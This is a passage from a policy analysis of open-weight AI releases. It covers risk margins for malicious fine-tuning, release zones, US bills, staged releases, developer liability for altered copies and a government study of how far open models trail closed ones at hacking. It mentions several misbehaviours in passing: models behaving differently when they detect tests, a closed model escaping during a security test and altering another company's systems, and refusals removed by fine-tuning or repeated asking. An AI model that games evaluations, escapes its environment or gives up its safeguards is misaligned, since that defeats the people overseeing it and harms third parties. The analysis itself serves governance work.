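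Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit on a hacking test is 60 points and a model scores 48 as released. A skilled team raises its score by 8 points through fine-tuning, and the testers add another 6 for better tools that may appear later. The total is 62, so the developer should not publish the weights. With the same allowances, an open model would have to score below 46 as released to pass. The 48-point model might still be acceptable as a closed service, because customers would get only the version that scores 48 as long as the safeguards held.

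Tse and colleagues don't use this sum or give figures for how wide the margin should be, but they do explain why it is needed. A closed provider can choose its users, while publishing the weights gives everyone access at once, from people who can only copy a jailbreak from a website to teams with nearly the resources of the original developer. A professional team can also strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for less skilled users to use.

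The largest models are harder to exploit because fine-tuning or even running them takes a lot of computing power. But Tse and colleagues cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous ability when their safeguards are removed. A developer planning a much larger model can't assume that the margin it used last time will still be enough.

### Green, yellow and red zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published turns the comparison into three zones.

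- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that somebody has altered maliciously. The developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with extra precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted researchers or approved users, or offers it as a hosted service while still deciding about the weights.
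- **Red:** the model has crossed a "red line", such as a specified level of ability in biology or hacking. The developer suspends or postpones release and evaluates the model again.

Tse and colleagues base a model's zone on its test scores, who could misuse it, where people might run it and how well society could withstand the harm. A model that could exploit a common software flaw might be too dangerous to publish in March but acceptable in September, once most companies had repaired the flaw.

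Yellow is the awkward zone for an open-weight developer. A closed provider can keep a risky model in it indefinitely by checking customers' identities and monitoring their requests, but neither precaution works once the weights are released. Delaying release doesn't make the model less capable, so it only postpones the same decision unless the developer removes the dangerous ability or outside defences improve.

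The framework is voluntary and calls for an overall judgement instead of a separate pass mark for each consideration, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) had already pointed out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Like the framework, it proposes tiers of access based on demonstrated safety, but it also calls for common standards and outside evaluators. Under a voluntary scheme, a company that postpones a release loses customers to one that doesn't.

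### What the bills in Congress would do

By early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in what a developer would have to do before publishing weights.

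The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would not require permission to release a model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model as a closed service for six months could not rely on its original assessment if it then decided to publish the weights.

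Under the bill's July text, protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An open-weight developer could therefore argue that wide access for hospitals and researchers justified some added danger. Government-licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's precautions met the standard, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill defines an assessment as covering the company's policies, monitoring and precautions. It does not specifically require anyone to fine-tune the model as an attacker would, although regulations could add that.

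The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. For open weights, this would work only if the order came before the developer uploaded them. The bill's bigger weakness is that it uses the same threshold as the state laws and so misses the same efficient models. The July text directs officials to consider better algorithms when they review the threshold, but they can only raise it.

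Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on approval. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer of an advanced model would need approval before release. Licensing suits open weights better than an emergency power does, because the government decides while it can still prevent publication. However, wrongly refusing a release does more harm when the model is open. A closed model that is refused release can still serve vetted customers, but refusing to let a developer publish weights removes the benefits that depend on having them, such as a hospital being able to run the model on its own computers.

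Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a more explicit bill in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would have prohibited deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal evaluation programme. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and weights on request.

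### Would the SAFE AI Act end open-weight releases?

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. In the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy says companies should show they have done their homework before a powerful system goes into wide use. Critics have claimed that the act would end the release of open weights. The sponsors describe a narrower aim, but their announcement doesn't mention open weights, so it doesn't directly answer the critics.

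The draft would grant broader powers than those statements suggest. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for some harms. None of these measures by itself bans publishing weights.

Their effect would depend on the standard that regulators applied. If a developer had to show that its safeguards would keep working after release, no highly capable open model could pass, because no known safeguard reliably survives determined fine-tuning. The critics would then be right in practice, whatever the sponsors intended. If the developer had to show only that the model would stay below a set level of danger even after others altered it, most of today's open models could probably still be released. Specifying the second standard in the law would settle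 much of the dispute.

Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If open models trail closed ones by as long as AISI estimated, they may match today's best closed models at hacking well before then.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated a weaker proposal among lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a copy that Politico obtained in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

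Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department could not issue the order itself under the draft. It would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

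This procedure fits open weights badly. A developer could publish while the court was still hearing the case, unless a judge first ordered it to wait. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because someone who downloads a model with dangerous biological knowledge might need months to use it, and a court might not consider that risk imminent on the day of publication. By the time the risk was imminent, a court order could reach only the developer's own copies.

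Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained proposals it had advocated openly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

| Proposal | Check on the developer | Power to stop a model | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Published safety framework; licensed assessors for the very largest developers | Commerce Department, if a catastrophe is imminent | New risk assessment, but no permission needed |
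| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | The regulator can withhold approval | No publication of a covered model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Emergency order against a serious and immediate danger | Depends on whether safeguards must survive modification |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Periodic outside evaluation | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Weights could be public before the court rules |

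### A voluntary review that leaves open models out

The federal government already reviews some models without such a law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions an executive order, signed shortly before June, that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. Little about the programme is public, so this is not certain.

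MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this gets the priorities wrong. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a configuration error during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported policy, that version would escape the review, even though Meta could never withdraw it after publication.

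He also considers the argument that testing an open model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards. He answers that people can get round closed models' safeguards too, for instance by fine-tuning a model through the provider's own service. This is true, but it understates the difference, since a closed provider can stop offering that service. A better answer is that testers can strip out the safeguards themselves and test the altered model. The government would then know how dangerous that model would be, even though testing can't prevent users from altering it.

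The current arrangement is voluntary mainly in name. In June 2026, the month of the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*. The advocacy group calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* objects that officials treated Anthropic's Fable 5 very differently from an OpenAI model with similar abilities, and lifted the restrictions without explaining why. A statute with published criteria would make such differences easier to challenge, though the officials applying it could still favour some companies.

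### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release lets developers learn from real use before making an irreversible decision. Its results have depended on whether the developer kept control of the weights.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so at first it released only a much smaller version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers tested how convincing readers found the text and whether extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector, which in the company's own tests recognised about 95% of the full model's output.

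OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers nine months to study machine-written text before the full model was available, but it did not make the model itself safer. OpenAI ended the delay after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. By then, two graduate students had built a similar model for about $50,000 of computing, which reduced the value of waiting. The delay may not have prevented any harm, since the full model might have caused little harm anyway.

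Meta tried a different method with the first LLaMA in February 2023, sending the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The leak ended the restricted stage before Meta could learn much from it, and outsiders were soon fine-tuning the model. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for general download.

A restricted download is only as secure as its least careful recipient. If each of *n* recipients has an independent probability *p* of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is:

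1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. A developer can avoid most of this risk by keeping the model on its own servers during the trial and letting partners use it there.

Anthropic used a staged release for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model. The company's tests showed the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so in April 2026 Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, which used the time to find and repair flaws in important software. The restricted stage ended in June with the public release of Fable 5.

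An open-weight developer can copy the first part of this plan but not the last. Anthropic could widen access while keeping the most dangerous uses behind a filter, whereas publishing the weights would have given everyone the unfiltered model. The closest equivalent for open weights would be the detachable modules that Roland and colleagues propose.

Z.ai followed a similar sequence for an open model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then opened access more widely through a hosted service, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues cite this as good practice. They don't report what the partners found or whether Z.ai changed the model as a result, so the case shows that an open-weight developer can delay releasing the weights, but not what the delay achieved.

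| Model | Restricted stage | What people learned or repaired | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Nine months; smaller versions first | Studies of misuse; a detector for its text | No strong evidence of misuse; others could build similar models |
| LLaMA (2023) | About a week; weights sent to approved researchers | Little before the leak | Somebody posted the files online |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | About two months; selected organisations only | Partners repaired software flaws | Anthropic released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards |
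| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Security partners, then hosted access | Not reported | Z.ai finished its evaluations and preparations |

### Who gains from a testing requirement?

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules their competitors can't meet. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require tests before deployment, continuous monitoring for misaligned behaviour and notification whenever a model bypassed its security controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, comments that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Anthropic has never published an open-weight model, and Masnick (2026), who runs the blog Techdirt, accuses it of opposing a ban on open weights while supporting rules that would remove what makes them useful.

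The suspicion is more justified for some of these rules than others. An open-weight developer can test a model before release just as a closed one can, although a thorough test costs a small company proportionally more. But the open-weight developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, notes that safety proposals often assume one company controls how a product is distributed and what happens to it afterwards. He reports that open-source developers persuaded California lawmakers to correct such assumptions in recent bills while keeping the bills' safety aims.

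Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act does by requiring licensed assessments only for the very largest. But a small company can publish a very capable model. Tse and colleagues would instead base the amount of testing on how close a model's capabilities come to those of the best closed models. Regardless of the company's size, a model well below that level would need only a simplified evaluation, while one that surpassed it would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit. This would spare most open developers intensive testing while still covering the releases that could add the most danger.

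### Finding enough evaluators

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concludes that CAISI's staffing and tools would limit how effective the requirement could be. If a developer released open weights after a missed deadline, it could not recall them if later testing found a problem.

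The institute also suggests that the government could do the work itself, since there are only about five frontier laboratories. This is reasonable for closed American models. Including open-weight models would add Chinese developers and more tests per model, because the evaluator would have to try various ways of altering each one. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face, and attacks as thorough as OpenAI's on gpt-oss would be far too expensive for most of them.

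Private evaluators could add capacity but might compete to be lenient. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warns that they would end up offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The July FRONTIER text tries to prevent this by requiring a licence and proof of independence. It also gives evaluators a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned the developer and been ignored.

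### Misuse that appears after the test

Even a competent evaluator can approve a model that later proves dangerous. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a good result may partly reflect how the model behaves when it detects a test. Users may also connect the model to tools or other models that did not exist when the evaluators tested it.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever the developer materially changes the training, the tools or the way it releases the model. This works well until the model is published. After that, developers can use a new test only to warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model. If a model enters the red zone after release, Tse and colleagues advise relying on defences elsewhere.

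This is a reason for a wide margin, but a wider margin also blocks more models that would have been harmless. Nobody yet has enough data to say how often testers make either mistake. Regulators could start collecting that data by recording each prediction before release and comparing it a year later with what people had managed to do with the altered model.

### Has a test ever changed a release?

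Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of what the model could do in tests, which is a clear case of testing changing a release. The model was closed, and Anthropic made the decision itself.

Evidence for open weights is much weaker. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss supported its plan to publish, and the AISI and CAISI report on Kimi K3 was an assessment, not a decision about release. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages but still published the full weights. No open-weight developer appears to have publicly abandoned a release because a test result crossed a limit it had set beforehand.

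That may mean that open models have so far stayed below the dangerous levels, or that developers set generous limits, don't test hard enough or don't disclose the models they withhold. A law could help distinguish these explanations by requiring developers to publish the limit before the test and the result afterwards, including for models they decide not to release.

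## Developer liability for published models

A developer has more reason to test a model thoroughly if it would have to pay for the harm the model causes. Liability law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can supply that reason without forbidding any release. It works through expected cost:

expected cost of liability = chance of harm × chance that victims win and collect × damages

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer certain to pay for any harm should buy it. If victims would collect only one time in ten, the safeguard saves the developer $500,000, and a developer that cared only about money would not buy it. The saving is equally small if victims always win but the developer has only $100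 million, because it cannot pay more than it has.

An article in Lawfare points out that the threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour before any court has ruled, because settlements cost money too.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. The safeguard above costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected loss, so a developer that left it out would be negligent under this test.

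Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous however carefully people do them.

Product liability makes manufacturers and some sellers pay for injuries caused by defects in a product's design, manufacture or warnings. In much of the United States, someone alleging a design defect must show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For an open-weight model, the alternative might be the same model trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training computation on filtering. A victim might also argue that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers, but a court could decide that a hosted service is a different product.

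### When a stranger alters the model

Suppose a company publishes a language model that refuses to explain how to make poisons. Someone fine-tunes the model to remove the refusals, gets a recipe from the altered copy and injures a neighbour with the poison. To win a negligence case against the company, the neighbour must prove four things.

| Element | What the neighbour must prove | Main obstacle |
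|---|---|---|
| Duty | The company owed people like the neighbour reasonable care | Courts seldom make one person responsible for preventing another's crime |
| Breach | The company took less care than it should have | No agreed standard exists for protecting open weights |
| Causation | The release led to the injury, and closely enough for the law to count it | The stranger altered the model, then chose to commit a crime |
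| Damage | The neighbour suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates | Little difficulty with a physical injury |

Causation is the hardest to prove, and it has two parts. The neighbour must first show that the injury would not have happened without the release. If the stranger could have found the same recipe through a web search or from an older open model, the company can argue that its model made no difference. This is the marginal risk argument applied to a single crime. The neighbour may also lack evidence, because the company has no records from a model run at home.

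The neighbour must then show that the link between the model's publication and the injury is close enough. Someone else's deliberate crime often breaks that link. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception when an act was careless because of the risk of that particular crime. This exception could help the neighbour, because people have fine-tuned thousands of open models to disable their safeguards, and the company would struggle to argue that the alteration was unforeseeable. But the company could argue that publishing the model was reasonable because other models were already as capable.

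Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove breach. Under product liability, they would have to prove a defect instead of breach. They would still have to prove causation in both cases.

### No ruling against a publisher of open weights

No court appears to have held a publisher of open weights liable for an injury that someone else caused with a modified copy. Getty Images won a small part of its British case against Stability AI in 2025, but that part concerned trade marks.

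The nearest American case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, involved a closed service. A mother sued over her son's suicide after he had used the company's chatbot. The court let a product liability claim proceed, as the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes, but did not decide who was at fault. Character.AI also ran the chatbot itself, so no outsider had altered the model beyond the company's control.

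Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. But Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who must pay when an AI agent causes harm or how careful a developer has to be. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to software acting by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

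California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. According to Humanoid Liability, a website that summarises AI laws, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that they took ordinary care. The company in the poisoning case would use these defences.

### What changes in Europe on 9 December

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true.

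Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A woman diagnosed with an illness after someone made fake nudes of her might therefore qualify, but humiliation alone would not be enough.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model without charge should be exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, as does collecting personal data for most purposes, but Alibaba or Meta may do neither when someone downloads a model. Weights published without training data, or under a licence that forbids certain uses, also may not count as open-source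 software.

If a business builds an exempt model into a product it sells, victims can sue that business, but not the model's original developer, for a defect in the model. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market also takes on a manufacturer's liability. In the poisoning case, the company would argue its model was safe when published and the stranger made it dangerous. The neighbour would reply that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. If a court agreed with the neighbour, the stranger's part in the injury would not reduce what the company owed.

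People harmed by a foreign manufacturer's product can usually sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. But a free download may have no importer, and the AI Act exempts most foreign developers of smaller open-source models from appointing a representative.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing for negligence by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, letting courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, how recent incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such a law. For now, negligence claims depend on each country's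 law.

### American bills and the fine-tuned copy

SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including those involving copies modified by others. Responsibility would have passed to the modifier only after fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The computing threshold is about 40,000 times what is needed to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B on 300 million tokens, so the original developer would have remained responsible for practically every copy with its safeguards removed. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators dropped liability provisions from California's 2025 law.

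Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October 2026. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a bill about harm done by a developer's AI agents, so it may not cover a model that only supplied a recipe. Its effect on open-weight models would depend on whether an agent built from a fine-tuned copy still counted as the original developer's.

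The draft SAFE AI Act raises the same question. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. An agent that broke into a company's network without instructions would fit that description, but the poisoning would fit it poorly because the stranger intended the harm. The description also leaves open whether a fine-tuned copy is still the developer's model. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs did not mention fine-tuning when it announced the proposal in November, and the sponsors were still asking for comments on the text.

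Stanciuc reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make a developer liable if it had not reasonably restricted its models' ability to hack. The bill includes criminal liability and also covers whoever operates the agent (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). For open weights, a court would have to decide whether a refusal that users can train away is a reasonable restriction. Other Senate negotiators have considered a statutory duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That could settle the first element of the neighbour's case, but causation would be as hard to prove as before.

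Several other proposals deal with modification directly. Under the *AI LEAD Act*, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a business that deploys an AI system can be liable if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the system. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reviewed in March 2026, would treat a deployer that substantially modifies a product as its developer. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a policy writer who has advised the Trump administration, goes further and makes anyone who fine-tunes a model the developer of the new version.

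The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would keep more of the responsibility with the original publisher. Its strict liability bill, in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. For five years after release, the publisher would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any derivative model. The institute's separate product liability bill would excuse the developer only if someone had altered the model both substantially and unforeseeably.

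| Proposal | Who would answer for a modified copy |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The original developer, unless the fine-tuning was enormous |
| CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act drafts | Unclear |
| AI LEAD Act | A deployer that substantially modifies the system can be liable |
| Trump America AI Act draft | A deployer that substantially modifies the product, as if it were the developer |
| Ball's draft statute | Whoever fine-tuned it |
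| Future of Life Institute, strict liability | The original developer, for foreseeable catastrophes within five years |
| Future of Life Institute, product liability | The original developer, unless the alteration was substantial and unforeseeable |

Under Ball's rule, the neighbour in the poisoning case could sue only the stranger, who may have no money. The institute's product liability rule would probably allow a claim against the company too, because removing refusals is a foreseeable alteration. The institute's strict liability bill would not apply to a single injury.

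### The case for making developers pay

Liability does not need a fixed technical standard. A compute threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, and a required test may become too easy. A duty to pay for harm gives developers a reason to adopt better safeguards as researchers invent them. Weil, writing for LawAI about SB 1047, wanted developers to ask what would make their systems safe instead of which requirements they had to meet.

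The costs would also fall on the people best able to prevent the harm. The developer chooses the training data, knows the test results and decides whether to publish, while the neighbour can do none of this. If the developer pays nothing, the neighbour pays for a decision that benefited someone else.

Weil answers the objection about innovation by saying that strict liability only makes developers pay for harm they cause. This argument is more convincing for closed models than for open ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a free model brings hospitals, researchers and small companies $100 million of benefits, earns its publisher $1 million and carries $10 million of expected harm. Society gains $90 million from the release, but a publisher that had to pay for all the harm would lose $9 million by releasing the model, so it would keep it private. A company selling access to a closed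 model could recover the same cost from its customers.

### Who could avoid paying

Liability works badly when victims cannot find the publisher or the publisher has little money. The people who upload deepfake models to Civitai often use pseudonyms, and many could not pay a large judgment. A victim of a Chinese developer's model might win in an American court and then find no American assets to seize. Suits against undressing apps avoid part of this problem by pursuing whoever runs the service.

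Liability is most likely to influence established companies with money and lawyers, and they may stop publishing models in response. In 2024, Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued against SB 1047 by predicting that developers would keep models closed to avoid responsibility for other people's modifications. Project DISCO, an industry-backed blog, also objects that developers cannot foresee or control every use of an open model.

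The cost of defending lawsuits can drive a supplier out of a market even when it usually wins. After the jaw-implant maker Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. DuPont won most of the cases but stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. In 1998 Congress passed a law that shielded such suppliers from many of these lawsuits. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, since DuPont sold an ordinary material and an AI developer designs the model's abilities.

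If cautious American companies stopped publishing models while foreign or anonymous publishers continued, users could switch to the models that remained. Liability would then reduce the number of careful publishers without reducing harm much. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

Badly designed liability rules could encourage companies to publish their models. In a statement for a Senate forum on AI, Mackenzie Arnold warned that if Congress penalised companies for letting thieves steal their model weights but left open release unrestricted, a company could escape the penalty by publishing the weights itself.

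### Safe harbours, insurance and control

A safe harbour protects a developer from some lawsuits if it takes specified precautions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls this the carrot and ordinary liability the stick. The value of a safe harbour depends on which precautions it requires. Illinois bill SB 3444, which OpenAI supported in April 2026, would have protected developers from claims over catastrophic harm if they published safety and transparency reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026). A developer that published the reports could therefore have avoided paying damages for 100 deaths caused by its carelessness.

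The federal RISE Act would require more disclosure, including training data, test methods and known failures, with updates within 30 days. But VentureBeat reports that its protection does not cover non-professional use, so it would not help the company in the poisoning case. A safe harbour for open weights could instead require worst-case fine-tuning tests and data filtering. This would reward precautions that still matter after release, but legislators would have to set a technical standard, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

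Compulsory insurance would deal with developers too poor to pay damages, though anonymous publishers would not buy it. An insurer would cover the damages and set each developer's premium according to the expected harm. Insurers need past losses to set a price, however, and there are almost none for open models. The Future of Life Institute doubts that victims and businesses further down the chain could insure against a catastrophe at all. Copies of open weights also remain in use after the developer stops paying premiums, so a policy would have to cover later years from the start. That may be feasible for a five-year liability period but not for an unlimited one.

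Haykel's "net" is a scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was at fault. It could help the neighbour even if nobody could identify the model's publisher. It would give riskier developers little reason to change unless they paid more into it than others.

Liability could also depend on how much control a developer has over its model. A publisher of open weights cannot monitor downloaded copies, which seems a reason to hold it less responsible than a closed provider, but lowering its liability would reward its choice to give up that control. LawAI recommends adjusting developers' obligations to whether a harm can be contained and remedied, which would mean heavier duties before release for developers of open-weight models.

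A court or legislature could combine the two by holding the publisher responsible for alterations that a competent test would have shown to be cheap and dangerous. Removing refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning would qualify. If an alteration needed millions of dollars and a specialist team, whoever made it would be responsible. SB 1047 set a similar threshold based on computation and cost, but it was so high that almost no modifier would have reached it.

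## Foreign models, export controls and constitutional limits

If the threat of lawsuits persuaded American companies to stop publishing weights, criminals could still download Chinese models. Any national release rule has this weakness, because it binds developers in one country while most of the strongest open models come from another. A rule's effect therefore depends largely on how capable the foreign models are. AISI's July 2026 study measured their capability in one dangerous area, hacking.

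### How far open models trail at hacking

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To estimate it, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It then compared their release dates with those of closed models that had performed about as well.

One test consisted of 70 short tasks in areas such as exploiting software flaws and breaking ciphers. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen require only a general technical background, 25 require one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 require three to ten years and 8 require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. The other test was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that was also used to test Kimi K3. Each model made ten attempts and could use up to 100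 million tokens in each.

| Open model | Closed match on the 70 tasks | Closed match on the network attack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI's headline lag of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking at the time of the tests. DeepSeek's model was further behind on the network attack. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

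The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus attempt, although repetition helps little if the model always gets stuck at the same step. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but asking again a few times was enough.

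AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. It treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. The study covers only hacking, not biology or other subjects.

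It also does not show whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If the lag is seven months, an open model would match them by November. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading closed models.

### What a national ban would delay

Suppose a government stops a domestic company from publishing a model. Harmful users then have to wait until a foreign developer publishes an equally capable one. The wait is roughly:

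delay = capability lag − time by which the blocked model trails the best closed model

If the result is negative, the delay is zero. If foreign models lag by six months, blocking a model as good as the best closed one would gain six months, and blocking one that was four months behind would gain two. Blocking one that was eight months behind would gain nothing, because an equally good foreign model would already be available.

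An American ban would therefore delay misuse only if it blocked a model better than the best Chinese open one. If the blocked model were weaker, almost all criminals who would have used it might switch to a Chinese one, since they have little reason to care where a model comes from.

Legitimate users would switch too. According to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, shutting down American open-weight development would shift global adoption of open AI towards Chinese models. The low prices that AISI recorded make this forecast plausible.

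### Banning Chinese models and controlling exports of weights

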